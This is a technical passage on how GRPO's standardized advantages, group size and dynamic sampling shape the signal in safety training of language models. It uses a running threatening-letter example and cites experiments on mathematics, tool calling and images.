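This makes the rate a useful early warning, but the correlation does not show how much harm the uniform groups cause, because model size, difficulty and group size also affect accuracy in other ways. Larger models generally had lower collapse rates, but they would have scored better anyway. In the main experiment, the 0.5-billion and 14-billion models had collapse rates of 45 and 28 per cent, and their scores were 48 points apart, whereas the fitted line predicts a gap of five points. Better evidence of harm comes from a modified GRPO in the same paper, which gives uniform groups a signal and raised average accuracy by four to six points.

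A single collapse rate is ambiguous in safety training because a model that always refuses and a model that always complies both have a rate of 100 per cent. All-safe and all-unsafe groups therefore need separate counts. Chen and colleagues tracked the all-unsafe share by itself in their comparison of GRPO variants.

### How large a group would have to be

Sampling more responses per prompt makes uniform groups rarer, and Bay and Yearick work out how many responses are needed. With binary rewards and standardized advantages, the strength of a prompt's update is σ. In a very large group, σ settles at √(p(1 − p)). In a small group its average is lower, partly because uniform groups contribute zeros. They call the ratio of the two the gradient fidelity, and for large groups it is approximately

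$$\varphi \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

Setting this equal to 1 − ε, where ε is the shortfall one will accept, and solving for G gives the group-size law:

$$G \geq \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

Near p = 0 and p = 1 the approximation asks for too few responses, so they also computed the exact requirement:

| Violation rate | 90% fidelity | 95% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
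| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

At a violation rate of 5 per cent, the law gives 53 as the number of responses needed for 95 per cent fidelity, but the exact number is 69. The same calculation gives about 340 responses at a violation rate of 1 per cent and more than 3,000 at 0.1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues sampled 72 responses per batch, enough for nine prompts in groups of eight or one prompt in a group of 69. At a violation rate of 5 per cent, groups of eight have a fidelity of 0.54. Increasing the group size to 69 makes the average update about 1.8 times as strong but takes 8.6 times as many samples. The larger group also gives a less noisy update, but when the violation rate is near 0 or 100 per cent, it is usually better to use a fixed number of samples on more prompts or more visits to each prompt.

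The law applies only to standardized advantages. With mean-centred advantages, groups of eight give seven eighths of the true gradient on average at every violation rate. Fidelity instead measures how much of GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts remains in a small group.

A moderately larger group can still help substantially. When Nie and colleagues raised G from 4 to 8 on GSM8K, the final accuracy of GRPO with standardized advantages, averaged over seven runs at each size, rose from 28.4 to 81.7 per cent. Both settings trained for 200 steps, so the runs with larger groups also learned from twice as many responses. He and colleagues found diminishing returns and recommend six to eight responses as the best balance of signal and computation. None of these experiments used a safety reward.

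### What happens as safety training succeeds

Safety training reduces the violation rate on the prompts it uses, which makes all-safe groups more common. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), the reward saturated quickly when the training prompts were all harmful, and the responses became much shorter. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the model came to solve nearly every prompt, and almost all groups were uniform by the end.

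Prompts also tend to stay solved. In the tool-calling experiments, when every response to a prompt was correct, every response on the next pass through the data was also correct more than 80 per cent of the time for single requests and more than 90 per cent of the time for conversations.

Eight safe responses are weak evidence that the model has stopped breaking the rule, because a prompt with a violation rate of 31 per cent still produces them one time in twenty. Chen and colleagues describe the all-safe case as saturation and consider it much less worrying than the all-unsafe one. That is reasonable when the model has stopped breaking the rule.

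A rarer violation can go unsampled for a whole training run. If the model writes the threatening letter once in a thousand attempts, and training uses the prompt four times with groups of eight, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of the 32 responses contains the letter. The reward then never penalizes the letter on this prompt. At that rate, if users sent the prompt a million times, the model would write about a thousand threatening letters.

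Classifier errors also matter more as violations become rare. If the classifier labels a group's only harmful response safe, the whole group looks safe and the violation goes uncorrected. If the classifier flags 1 per cent of safe responses and the true violation rate is 0.1 per cent, about ten of every eleven flagged responses are harmless, and most mixed groups push the model away from acceptable answers.

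Larger groups don't help with a violation that no training prompt elicits. The model might always refuse a plain request for a threatening letter but write the letter when a user presents the request as a scene in a play. If the training set contains only the plain request, every sampled response to it is safe, and the model improves on the play version only if training on other prompts generalizes to it.

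One way to get such violations into the training groups is to start from situations that produce them. *MiRL* (2026) does this for command-line agents. Each training situation starts with a prefix, a stretch of earlier work linked to a defined misbehaviour. The agent continues from there in groups of 16, and a second model gives a binary verdict on its next five steps. If the misbehaviour is common after that prefix, mixed groups should be common too, even when it is rare in ordinary use. Someone must first identify the misbehaviour and define it for the judge.

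## What does dividing by the standard deviation do to small differences and large penalties?

A group gives no reward gradient only when all its rewards are exactly equal. This happens often with binary classifiers but rarely with a reward model that scores safety on a continuous scale, because eight different responses usually get slightly different scores.

Suppose the model again writes the threatening letter in all eight responses, and a continuous safety model scores them between 0 for unsafe and 1 for safe. Seven letters score 0.02 and one scores 0.03, perhaps because it ends more politely. The group mean is 0.02125 and σ is 0.0033, so the politer letter has a standardized advantage of 0.00875/0.0033, or +2.65. Under the binary classifier, a single refusal alongside seven threatening letters gets the same advantage.

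Subtracting the mean removes the level of the scores, and dividing by σ removes the size of the gap. All that remains is the pattern of one response standing apart from seven:

| Group | Reward of the seven | Reward of the eighth | Mean-centred advantage of the eighth | Standardized advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven letters, one refusal | 0 | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| Eight letters, one slightly politer | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.00875 | +2.65 |
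| Seven refusals, one letter | 1 | 0 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| Eight refusals, one slightly curter | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.00875 | −2.65 |

In the second row, training reinforces a violation as strongly as it would reinforce the group's only refusal. The politer letter may be slightly less harmful, but a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence for that.

The last row matters more as training succeeds. A group of eight refusals produces no update with a binary classifier, because all eight get the same reward, but with a continuous score it still produces a full-sized update. The direction of that update depends on whatever made one refusal score 0.98 and another 0.97.

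The value 2.65 is also the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no standardized advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, where G is the number of responses in the group. Near-ties therefore produce updates of limited size, but that size is the same as for a real difference in safety.

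### How much ε helps

At its usual settings, the constant ε in the denominator barely reduces these advantages. In the group of eight letters, it lowers the advantage of +2.65 by 0.03 per cent when ε is one millionth and by 0.3 per cent when ε is one hundred-thousandth. The advantage is halved when ε equals σ, which, for an ε of one millionth, happens only when the scores differ by about three millionths.

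A much larger ε separates the two cases. With ε at 0.01, the politer letter's advantage falls to 0.66, while the lone refusal's advantage under the binary classifier is still 2.57. But that value suits only rewards between 0 and 1. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, the same ε has little effect.

The position of the constant also matters. The *Dual-Channel* formula adds it to the variance before taking the square root, so a constant of one millionth keeps the denominator from falling below 0.001. If seven letters score 0.020 and one scores 0.021, the top letter's advantage is 0.83 with the constant inside the root and 2.64 with it outside.

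### Noise becomes a full-sized update

A reward model's score depends on safety and also on features that have nothing to do with safety, such as length or tone. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats those unrelated features as noise added to a response's true quality. If the noise is independent of quality, its average share of the variance within a group is

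$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

where Var(f) is the variance of true quality and τ² is the variance of the noise. The squares of the standardized advantages in a group always average 1, ignoring ε. So if 90 per cent of the variance is noise, 90 per cent of a full-sized set of advantages is noise as well.

If noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.01, it makes up about 0.1 per cent of the variance in a group with one refusal and seven letters, where true safety has a standard deviation of about 0.33. In a group of eight letters where true safety has a standard deviation of only 0.0033, noise makes up 90 per cent. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the gradient. It derives a lower bound on the error of a prompt's standardized update. For a given amount of noise, that bound is inversely proportional to the variance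 of the prompt's rewards.

Random noise tends to cancel over many groups, but a consistent preference adds up. If the reward model always gives politer letters an extra 0.01, every near-tied group pushes the model toward politeness, and it learns to make its threats more polite.

### Evidence from training runs

The best-known report of this problem is *Pref-GRPO*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on groups of eight images per prompt. When the scoring model HPSv2 supplied the reward, scores kept rising while the images became heavily over-saturated at around step 160. When UnifiedReward supplied it, scores also rose and the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

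They attribute both failures to an "illusory advantage". Similar images get nearly identical scores, and a small σ turns the gaps into large advantages. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered within groups than UnifiedReward's, and its images failed sooner, as this explanation predicts. (Their analysis describes the gradient as proportional to 1/σ. The centred rewards shrink along with σ, though, so the update stays the same size as scores converge.)

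To fix this, they replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons within the group that it wins. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates reduced the drift toward dark images and raised the score on their benchmark from 63.6 to 64.3. Using a model trained to directly compare pairs of images raised the benchmark score to 69.5.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of dividing by σ. If eight images have a strict ranking, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. After standardization the best image gets +1.53 and the worst −1.53, however close their original scores were, so near-tied groups still produce full-sized updates. Win rates do prevent a single outlier from getting a standardized score of 2.65. A more direct test would keep the original scores and drop the division, but the ablations change the reward instead.

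*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a problem with near-ties when training language models to recommend items. One version of its reward is the fraction of people who named the recommended item. If one list in a group contains an item that 1 of 40 people named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained without trouble once the method also controlled for length, and the paper calls the amplification a worst case. A safety reward that averages the verdicts of several judges would have the same structure, with one dissenting judge in place of the one vote.

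*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also tested removing the division, which improved results when the reward was dense and noisy but made little difference for binary rewards in mathematics. None of these runs used a safety reward, so the size of the effect in safety training can only be inferred.

### Large penalties lose their size

A larger penalty can't help when every response in a group breaks the rule. In mixed groups, one might expect it to help. Suppose one response in a group of G is a violation with a reward of −P and the others earn 0. The mean is −P/G, so the violation is P(G − 1)/G below it. The standard deviation is P√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives

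$$\hat{A}_{\text{violation}} = -\frac{P(G-1)/G}{P\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty P, so in a group of eight, penalties of 1, 10 and 100 all give an advantage of −2.65. The advantage does change with group size, to −3.87 for 16 responses and −7.94 for 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in severity between prompts. A developer might set a penalty of 1 for an insult and 100 for instructions for making a weapon. If each appears once among eight responses to a different prompt, and the other seven are safe, both get an advantage of −2.65, and the hundredfold difference has no effect on training.

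When the safe responses also differ in reward, a large penalty does have an effect, though probably not the intended one. Suppose four of the safe replies to the letter prompt offer useful alternatives and earn 1, three are flat refusals that earn 0, and the eighth response is the letter:

| Penalty for the letter | Useful safe reply | Flat refusal | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
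| 10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 pushes the letter down less than 1 per cent harder, but it shrinks the advantage gap between a useful reply and a flat refusal from 0.28 to 0.03. This group then does little to train the model to prefer useful replies to refusals. If the advantages were mean-centred but not divided by the standard deviation, the gap would stay at 1 and the push against the letter would grow with the penalty.

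In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Rewards of 0.03 and 0.02 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and −100, which explains the earlier *GradAlign* example.

### Adding safety and helpfulness before standardizing

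Safety training usually rewards helpfulness as well, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe. The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add them and standardize the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, notes that the component that varies most within the group can then dominate the advantage, regardless of how much the developer meant it to matter.

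Suppose the safety reward is 0 or 1 and the helpfulness reward runs from 0 to 10. Seven of eight responses are refusals, which earn 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, a total of 4. The eighth, a threatening letter, does what the user asked, so it earns 0 for safety and 9 for helpfulness, a total of 9. After dividing by the standard deviation, the letter's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The refusals would score higher than the letter only if the safety reward had a weight above 6.

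*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how summed rewards lose information. Its basic case has two responses and two binary rewards, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. Whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, the standardized advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. (The value is 0.707 instead of 1 because the paper uses the sample formula for σ.) So when the other response fails both rewards, a response that satisfies both gets the same advantage as a response that satisfies only one.

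Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) standardizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums across the whole batch to keep the overall scale steady. Before that last step, two responses with total rewards of 0 and 2 get −1.414 and +1.414, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.707 and +0.707.

In the letter example, GDPO gives the letter −2.65 for safety and +2.65 for helpfulness, which cancel. Any safety weight above 1 then makes the sum negative, so training makes the letter less likely. The weight is easier to interpret because its effect no longer depends on the scale of the helpfulness score. But standardizing each reward separately still enlarges tiny differences within that reward and discards the size of a penalty.

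GDPO also helps less with conflicting rewards than Liu and colleagues suggest. They consider three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each response totals 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues state that the advantages would be nonzero. Each reward equals 1 minus the other, so their standardized advantages are opposites and cancel. In safety training, this is a group with two unhelpful refusals and one helpful violation. Unequal weights make the advantages nonzero, but in this binary case they do the same for a plain sum of the rewards.

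Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO.

They also trained mathematics models to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. The untrained model scored 29.8 per cent, so GDPO roughly preserved accuracy while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent.

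Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and raised that model's AIME score under GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. Applied to safety, the same idea would give the threatening letter no credit for helpfulness. Its total would then be 0, against 4 for each refusal, and its advantage would be −2.65 with no change to the weights.

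### Extra weight for prompts near 0 and 100 per cent

With a single binary reward, these distortions are much milder. In a mixed group of eight, σ lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by between 2 and 3.02. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* states that this multiplier differs by a factor of at most 1.51 between any two mixed groups.

The division still changes what training aims for. Mean-centred advantages give the gradient ∇p the same weight for every prompt, while standardized advantages give it a weight that depends on p. In a very large group, where σ settles at √(p(1 − p)), that weight is

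$$w(p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The function 2 arcsin √p has slope w(p), so GRPO with large groups raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, while training with mean-centred advantages raises the average of p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Statisticians have long used the same arcsine transform because it makes the sampling error of a proportion nearly the same at every value of p.

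The two objectives can rank improvements differently. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.10 to the plain objective, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04. On the arcsine scale, the same changes add 0.20 and 0.25. An arcsine objective arguably suits safety training, since a nearly safe prompt can still produce many violations once millions of people use the model.

Small groups blunt this effect:

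| Violation rate | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.86 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 | 2.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 2.61 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 31.6 | 2.64 |

In groups of eight, the weight never exceeds √7, or about 2.65, because when the violation rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent, nearly every mixed group has just one response that differs from the other seven. A prompt with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent gets about 16 times the weight of a prompt with a rate of 50 per cent in very large groups, but only 1.4 times in groups of eight.

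Bay and Yearick used the recorded solve rates in Big-Math to estimate what share of the total gradient would go to problems that the model solved less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the time. Assuming very large groups, the share was 13.9 per cent without dividing by the standard deviation and 24.7 per cent with it. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent.

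In *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues make a related complaint about models that take images as well as text. They argue that a small σ gives too much weight to groups that are almost entirely right or wrong, and they replace it with one σ shared among prompts of similar difficulty. But with their binary rewards and eight responses per prompt, dividing by σ scales up a mixed group by at most 1.51 times as much as an even split. A seven-to-one group, which gets that maximum, still gives a smaller update than an even split.

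### The case for dividing

A developer arguably wants a larger update when a violation is rare. When one response in eight breaks the rule, dividing by σ triples the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division would shrink the advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate could replace the part of this factor that all groups share. The factor for one violation in eight is about 1.5 times the factor for an evenly split group.

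The tool-calling experiment gives a stronger argument for the division. When Liu and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the models produced the correct format 0 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for standard GRPO. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. A likely explanation is that some groups differed only in format, and without the division their updates were outweighed by those from other groups. Inflating small differences helps when they aren't just noise, and it could also help a safety reward on a smaller scale than the helpfulness reward.

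*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for dividing by the standard deviation, based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule sets the step size to one divided by the curvature. In a simplified model, the paper proves that near the current parameters a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times σ = √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of its binary reward. Dividing by σ therefore takes longer steps where the curvature is low.

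Their proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, that gradients are exact, and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the same method without the division when σ averages less than 0.4 over prompts and steps, as it did in the runs they measured. In a real model, they also found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and an estimate of curvature taken at the same point in training. The two were unrelated when measured at different points.

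The argument does not extend to near-tied safety scores, because it uses the true standard deviation over every response the model might give, whereas GRPO uses the standard deviation of one sampled group. Suppose 1 per cent of the model's responses are refusals that score 0.98 and the rest are letters that score about 0.02. The true standard deviation is then about 0.096. Most groups of eight contain only letters, and if the standard deviation of their scores is 0.0033, GRPO divides by a number 29 times smaller than the true one.

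For binary rewards, the experiments partly support the defence. Ge and colleagues compared dividing by each group's σ, dividing by one σ for the whole batch, and not dividing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on easy and hard school-level problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The numbers are final accuracy averaged over three runs, and the last column measures accuracy on the training problems themselves:

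| Division | 1.5B, easy | 1.5B, hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the group's σ | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| By the batch's σ | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

At the smaller size, dividing by the group's σ scored highest on every test, 2.1 to 4.2 points above no division. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the tuning did not favour division. At the larger size, the differences were within the variation between runs. In a separate 7B run on harder training problems, dividing by the group's σ scored about six points higher on the AMC competition benchmark, but this was a single run.

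Ge and colleagues give three reasons for the lack of gain. With eight binary rewards, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any scaling that all prompts share. The 7B model also solved 68 per cent of the training problems at the start, so few prompts still gave a gradient, and those had similar success rates. The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed that normalization "consistently improves stability and convergence". The later results support the narrower claim that normalization helps when the prompts that still give a gradient differ in difficulty.

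The variant that scored highest in the 7B comparison kept the division but drew each prompt with a probability proportional to a running average of that prompt's recent σ, so it rarely trained on prompts whose groups were mostly uniform. It reached 87.1 per cent, one point above the variant without division, and its lead was clearest early in training.

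## What does dynamic sampling do to the safety signal?

Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups, which contribute nothing to the gradient, and samples other prompts until the batch holds only groups whose rewards differ. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *DAPO* as one of four changes to GRPO, which they collectively call Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO). They were training a model to solve competition mathematics and were concerned that, as it improved, more prompts would get only correct answers. Fewer prompts in each batch would then produce a gradient, making the batch gradient smaller and noisier.

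One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample G responses to each.
2. Score every response, here with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
3. Count the correct responses in each group. If the count is 0 or G, discard the whole group. Otherwise add the group to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups for a full batch, draw more prompts and go back to sampling.
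5. Compute the standardized advantages for the groups in the buffer and update the model.

Yu and colleagues used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, so every training step used 8,192 responses from mixed groups, however many the model had to generate. The trainer split these into 16 gradient updates of 512 responses each. The rule discards groups that fail the test but keeps their prompts in the data set, so those prompts can be sampled again later.

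### What the mathematics experiments measured

Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B, and scored each version on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. With every change except dynamic sampling, the score was 42 per cent. Adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50 per cent, the largest gain from any single change.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems. A later reproduction, reported in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for that library's DAPO code, found a smaller gain, with 52 per cent for dynamic sampling and 50 without it on the same hardware and code version.

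Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, started from Reinforce, the basic policy gradient method, which uses the raw reward as the advantage. With rewards of 1 and −1, an all-wrong group still affects training under Reinforce, because every response in it gets −1 and training makes them all less likely. They then tested the effect of removing different groups, using LLaMA-3.2-3B with four responses per prompt. Removing the all-wrong groups improved the training reward substantially, while removing only the all-correct groups did little. Removing both gave a slightly better reward and steadier entropy, and also dividing by the standard deviation added little.

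They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mainly from discarding all-wrong prompts, which GRPO does without an explicit filter. The final scores fit this conclusion. Averaged over three benchmarks, the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 53.9 per cent with Reinforce, 56.3 with GRPO and 56.4 with Reinforce-Rej, a version of Reinforce that drops both all-wrong and all-correct prompts. One ablation fits badly, because subtracting the group mean from the Reinforce rewards also stops all-wrong and all-correct groups from contributing to the update, yet it raised the KL divergence and did not improve the reward.

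This is evidence that penalizing every response in an all-wrong group can do harm. It is weak evidence that dynamic sampling helps GRPO, since GRPO already ignores those groups and adding an explicit filter gained only a tenth of a point.

### How libraries implement the rule

The published implementations differ mostly in what they test and in what they do when too few groups pass.

verl discards a group when a chosen metric is the same for all its responses. The example uses accuracy, but the developer can choose a reward score instead. It samples 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512 and cuts off any surplus. After ten rounds without a full batch it stops with an error that tells the developer to check the data.

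NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter on the reward itself, which keeps a group only if the standard deviation of its rewards is above zero. A cache holds the groups that pass until there are enough. The example configuration uses the same sizes and ten-round limit as verl's, and raises an error when it reaches that limit. Swift, another training library, also skips groups with zero standard deviation and limits the number of attempts.

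*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, samples 12 times as many prompts as it needs in a single pass. It filters groups of responses only on the reward for a correct query result, keeping those where that reward's standard deviation exceeds one millionth. If too few groups pass, the unfilled places in the batch contribute no gradient, so the update is weaker but the run continues.

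Successful safety training leads to a shortage of mixed groups, which contain both safe and unsafe responses. If every harmful prompt in a data set had a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 would be mixed. Ten rounds of 1,536 prompts would yield about 244 mixed groups, fewer than half of the 512 needed, and both example configurations would stop with an error. The same error would occur if the violation rate were 99.9 per cent.

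### What the filter does to the average update

All of these experiments used mathematics or other tasks with checkable answers, so anyone applying the filter to safety has to infer its effect from the rule. A short calculation covers most of it. Let q be the share of sampled groups that are mixed. Uniform groups contribute zero, so the average reward gradient over all groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = q\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] + (1-q)\cdot 0$$

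The average over the groups that the filter keeps is therefore E[g]/q, which points in the same direction as the plain GRPO average but is 1/q times as long. Because that factor is the same for every prompt, the filter doesn't change the prompts' relative weights when replacements come from the same pool.

Dynamic sampling makes the gradient less noisy. If half of all groups are uniform, the filtered batch has twice as many groups with a gradient, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly √2. A plain GRPO run with twice as many prompts per step would get much the same improvement. Unlike a larger batch, though, the filter adjusts automatically as q changes and skips the training computation for groups that would have contributed nothing.

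On this account, the filter keeps the safety signal strong but adds nothing to it. A prompt on which the model always writes the threatening letter gives no reward gradient with or without the filter, so the failure stays uncorrected. The filter also makes the failure easier to miss, because the batch is full, the gradient is healthy, and the metric NVIDIA advises monitoring, the average reward of the kept groups, leaves out every all-unsafe group. The violation rate has to be measured on the responses before filtering.

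The filter does change the terms that don't depend on the reward. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus apply only to responses in the batch, so a discarded group gets neither. This may be an improvement for an all-unsafe prompt, since the unsafe diversification that Chen and colleagues describe comes from those two terms. Filtering would remove its direct cause, although training on other prompts could still make the unsafe responses more varied.

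### Prompts that are always safe

When every response in a group is safe, GRPO's reward creates no pressure to stay safe, so discarding the group removes only its KL penalty, which usually pulls the model towards its state before safety training.

The model's safe behaviour on the prompts that the filter drops can still erode, because updates from other prompts continue at full strength and nothing opposes them there until a violation turns up in a sample. If the violation rate on the threatening letter prompt drifts up to 5 per cent, about a third of its groups of eight responses will contain both safe and unsafe ones, and the filter will keep those groups for training. At 1 per cent, only about one group in thirteen will.

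Stricter filters are worse suited to safety. *ReNCE* (2026) trains on a mathematics prompt only if at least half of the responses are wrong, which worked better than removing uniform groups alone. It also permanently removes any prompt that the model solves more than 80 per cent of the time. In safety training with groups of eight, the first rule would discard the group with seven refusals and one threatening letter, and the second would delete the prompt from the data set. One violation in eight is a serious safety failure, whereas a model has little left to learn from a mathematics prompt it answers correctly seven times out of eight.

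### Harmful and harmless prompts in one batch

Safety training usually mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the filter changes the proportions of the mixture. Suppose a run draws equal numbers of each, and the rewards differ in 10 per cent of the harmful groups and 60 per cent of the harmless ones:

| Batch of 512 groups | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by plain GRPO | 256 | 256 |
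| Of these, groups with a gradient | 26 | 154 |
| Kept by dynamic sampling | 73 | 439 |

Dynamic sampling cuts the share of harmful prompts in the batch from half to one seventh. But under plain GRPO there was already only one harmful group with a gradient for every six harmless ones, so the balance between the two reward signals doesn't change. Both signals become 2.9 times as strong, but AdamW largely cancels a factor that all prompts share.

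The filter makes the imbalance between the two kinds of prompt visible, and the imbalance grows as training succeeds. Once only 1 per cent of harmful groups are mixed, meaning they contain both safe and unsafe responses, about eight of the 512 places go to harmful prompts. A developer who wants a fixed proportion would have to fill a separate quota for each kind of prompt. This would give harmful prompts more relative weight, but it would require far more sampling. At the same 1 per cent rate, filling 256 places with harmful groups would mean sampling about 25,600 of them.

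### The price of a mixed group

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, work out this cost in general. If a share q(p) of a prompt's groups is mixed, the trainer must sample G/q(p) responses on average for each group it keeps. When p is small this comes to about 1/p. By symmetry it is about 1/v when violations are rare:

| Violation rate | Responses per kept group, G = 8 | Responses per kept group, G = 16 |
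|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 16 |
| 5% or 95% | 24 | 29 |
| 1% or 99% | 104 | 108 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

A run needs less sampling than the bottom row shows, as long as it can use easier prompts in place of the hard ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the filter sampled 3.5 times as many groups as it used. Yu and colleagues report that their total training time hardly changed, because a few very long responses dominate the sampling time in each round and the model needed fewer steps.

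Dynamic sampling becomes extremely inefficient when nearly every available prompt is hard. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pictures of Sudoku puzzles. When DAPO reached the 9×9 puzzles, 99.7 per cent of its groups had no variation in accuracy, so it had to sample over 300 groups for each one it kept. It eventually solved 8.6 per cent of those puzzles, compared with 3.9 per cent for plain GRPO.

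Their alternative chooses prompts before sampling. It sorts puzzles into narrow bands of difficulty and trains only on a band where the model's current accuracy is between 30 and 80 per cent, moving to harder puzzles as the model improves. A model trained this way, with the same number of sampled responses, solved 21.9 per cent of the 9×9 puzzles. With only the three grid sizes as bands, the figure fell to 1.2 per cent, so the approach depends on small enough steps in difficulty. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) also selects prompts before sampling, using a model that predicts each prompt's success rate.

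A safety version might begin with harmful prompts that the model sometimes refuses, then move on to those it never refuses once refusals become more common. The upper limit would need to change, because Li and colleagues stop training when accuracy in every band exceeds 80 per cent, and a safety run with that rule could end with almost one response in five still unsafe.

### Two groups that the filter should drop and doesn't

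The examples so far assume a binary safety reward, for which the rewards are all equal exactly when the responses are all safe or all unsafe. With other rewards, this is not always true.

Take eight threatening letters and a reward that adds a safety score of 0 or 1 to a helpfulness score from 0 to 10. Every letter gets 0 for safety, but some do the job better than others:

| | Best letter | Two good letters | Three average letters | Two poor letters |
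|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, and total | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Standardized advantage | +1.51 | +0.76 | 0 | −1.51 |

The total rewards have a standard deviation of 1.32, so dynamic sampling keeps the group if it tests the total reward. The group contains no information about safety, so its update only trains the model to write better threats, by making the most effective letter more likely and the least effective ones less likely. Plain GRPO would do the same with this group, but a developer who turned on dynamic sampling to remove all-unsafe groups might assume the problem was gone.

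Mathematics has a close parallel. When Li and colleagues rewarded partly correct Sudoku grids, some wrong answers could score higher than others even in groups with no correct answer. The model's overall score fell from 58.6 to 23.7 per cent, and it solved none of the 9×9 puzzles. For a similar reason, they exclude the format reward from the accuracy figure used to select prompts.

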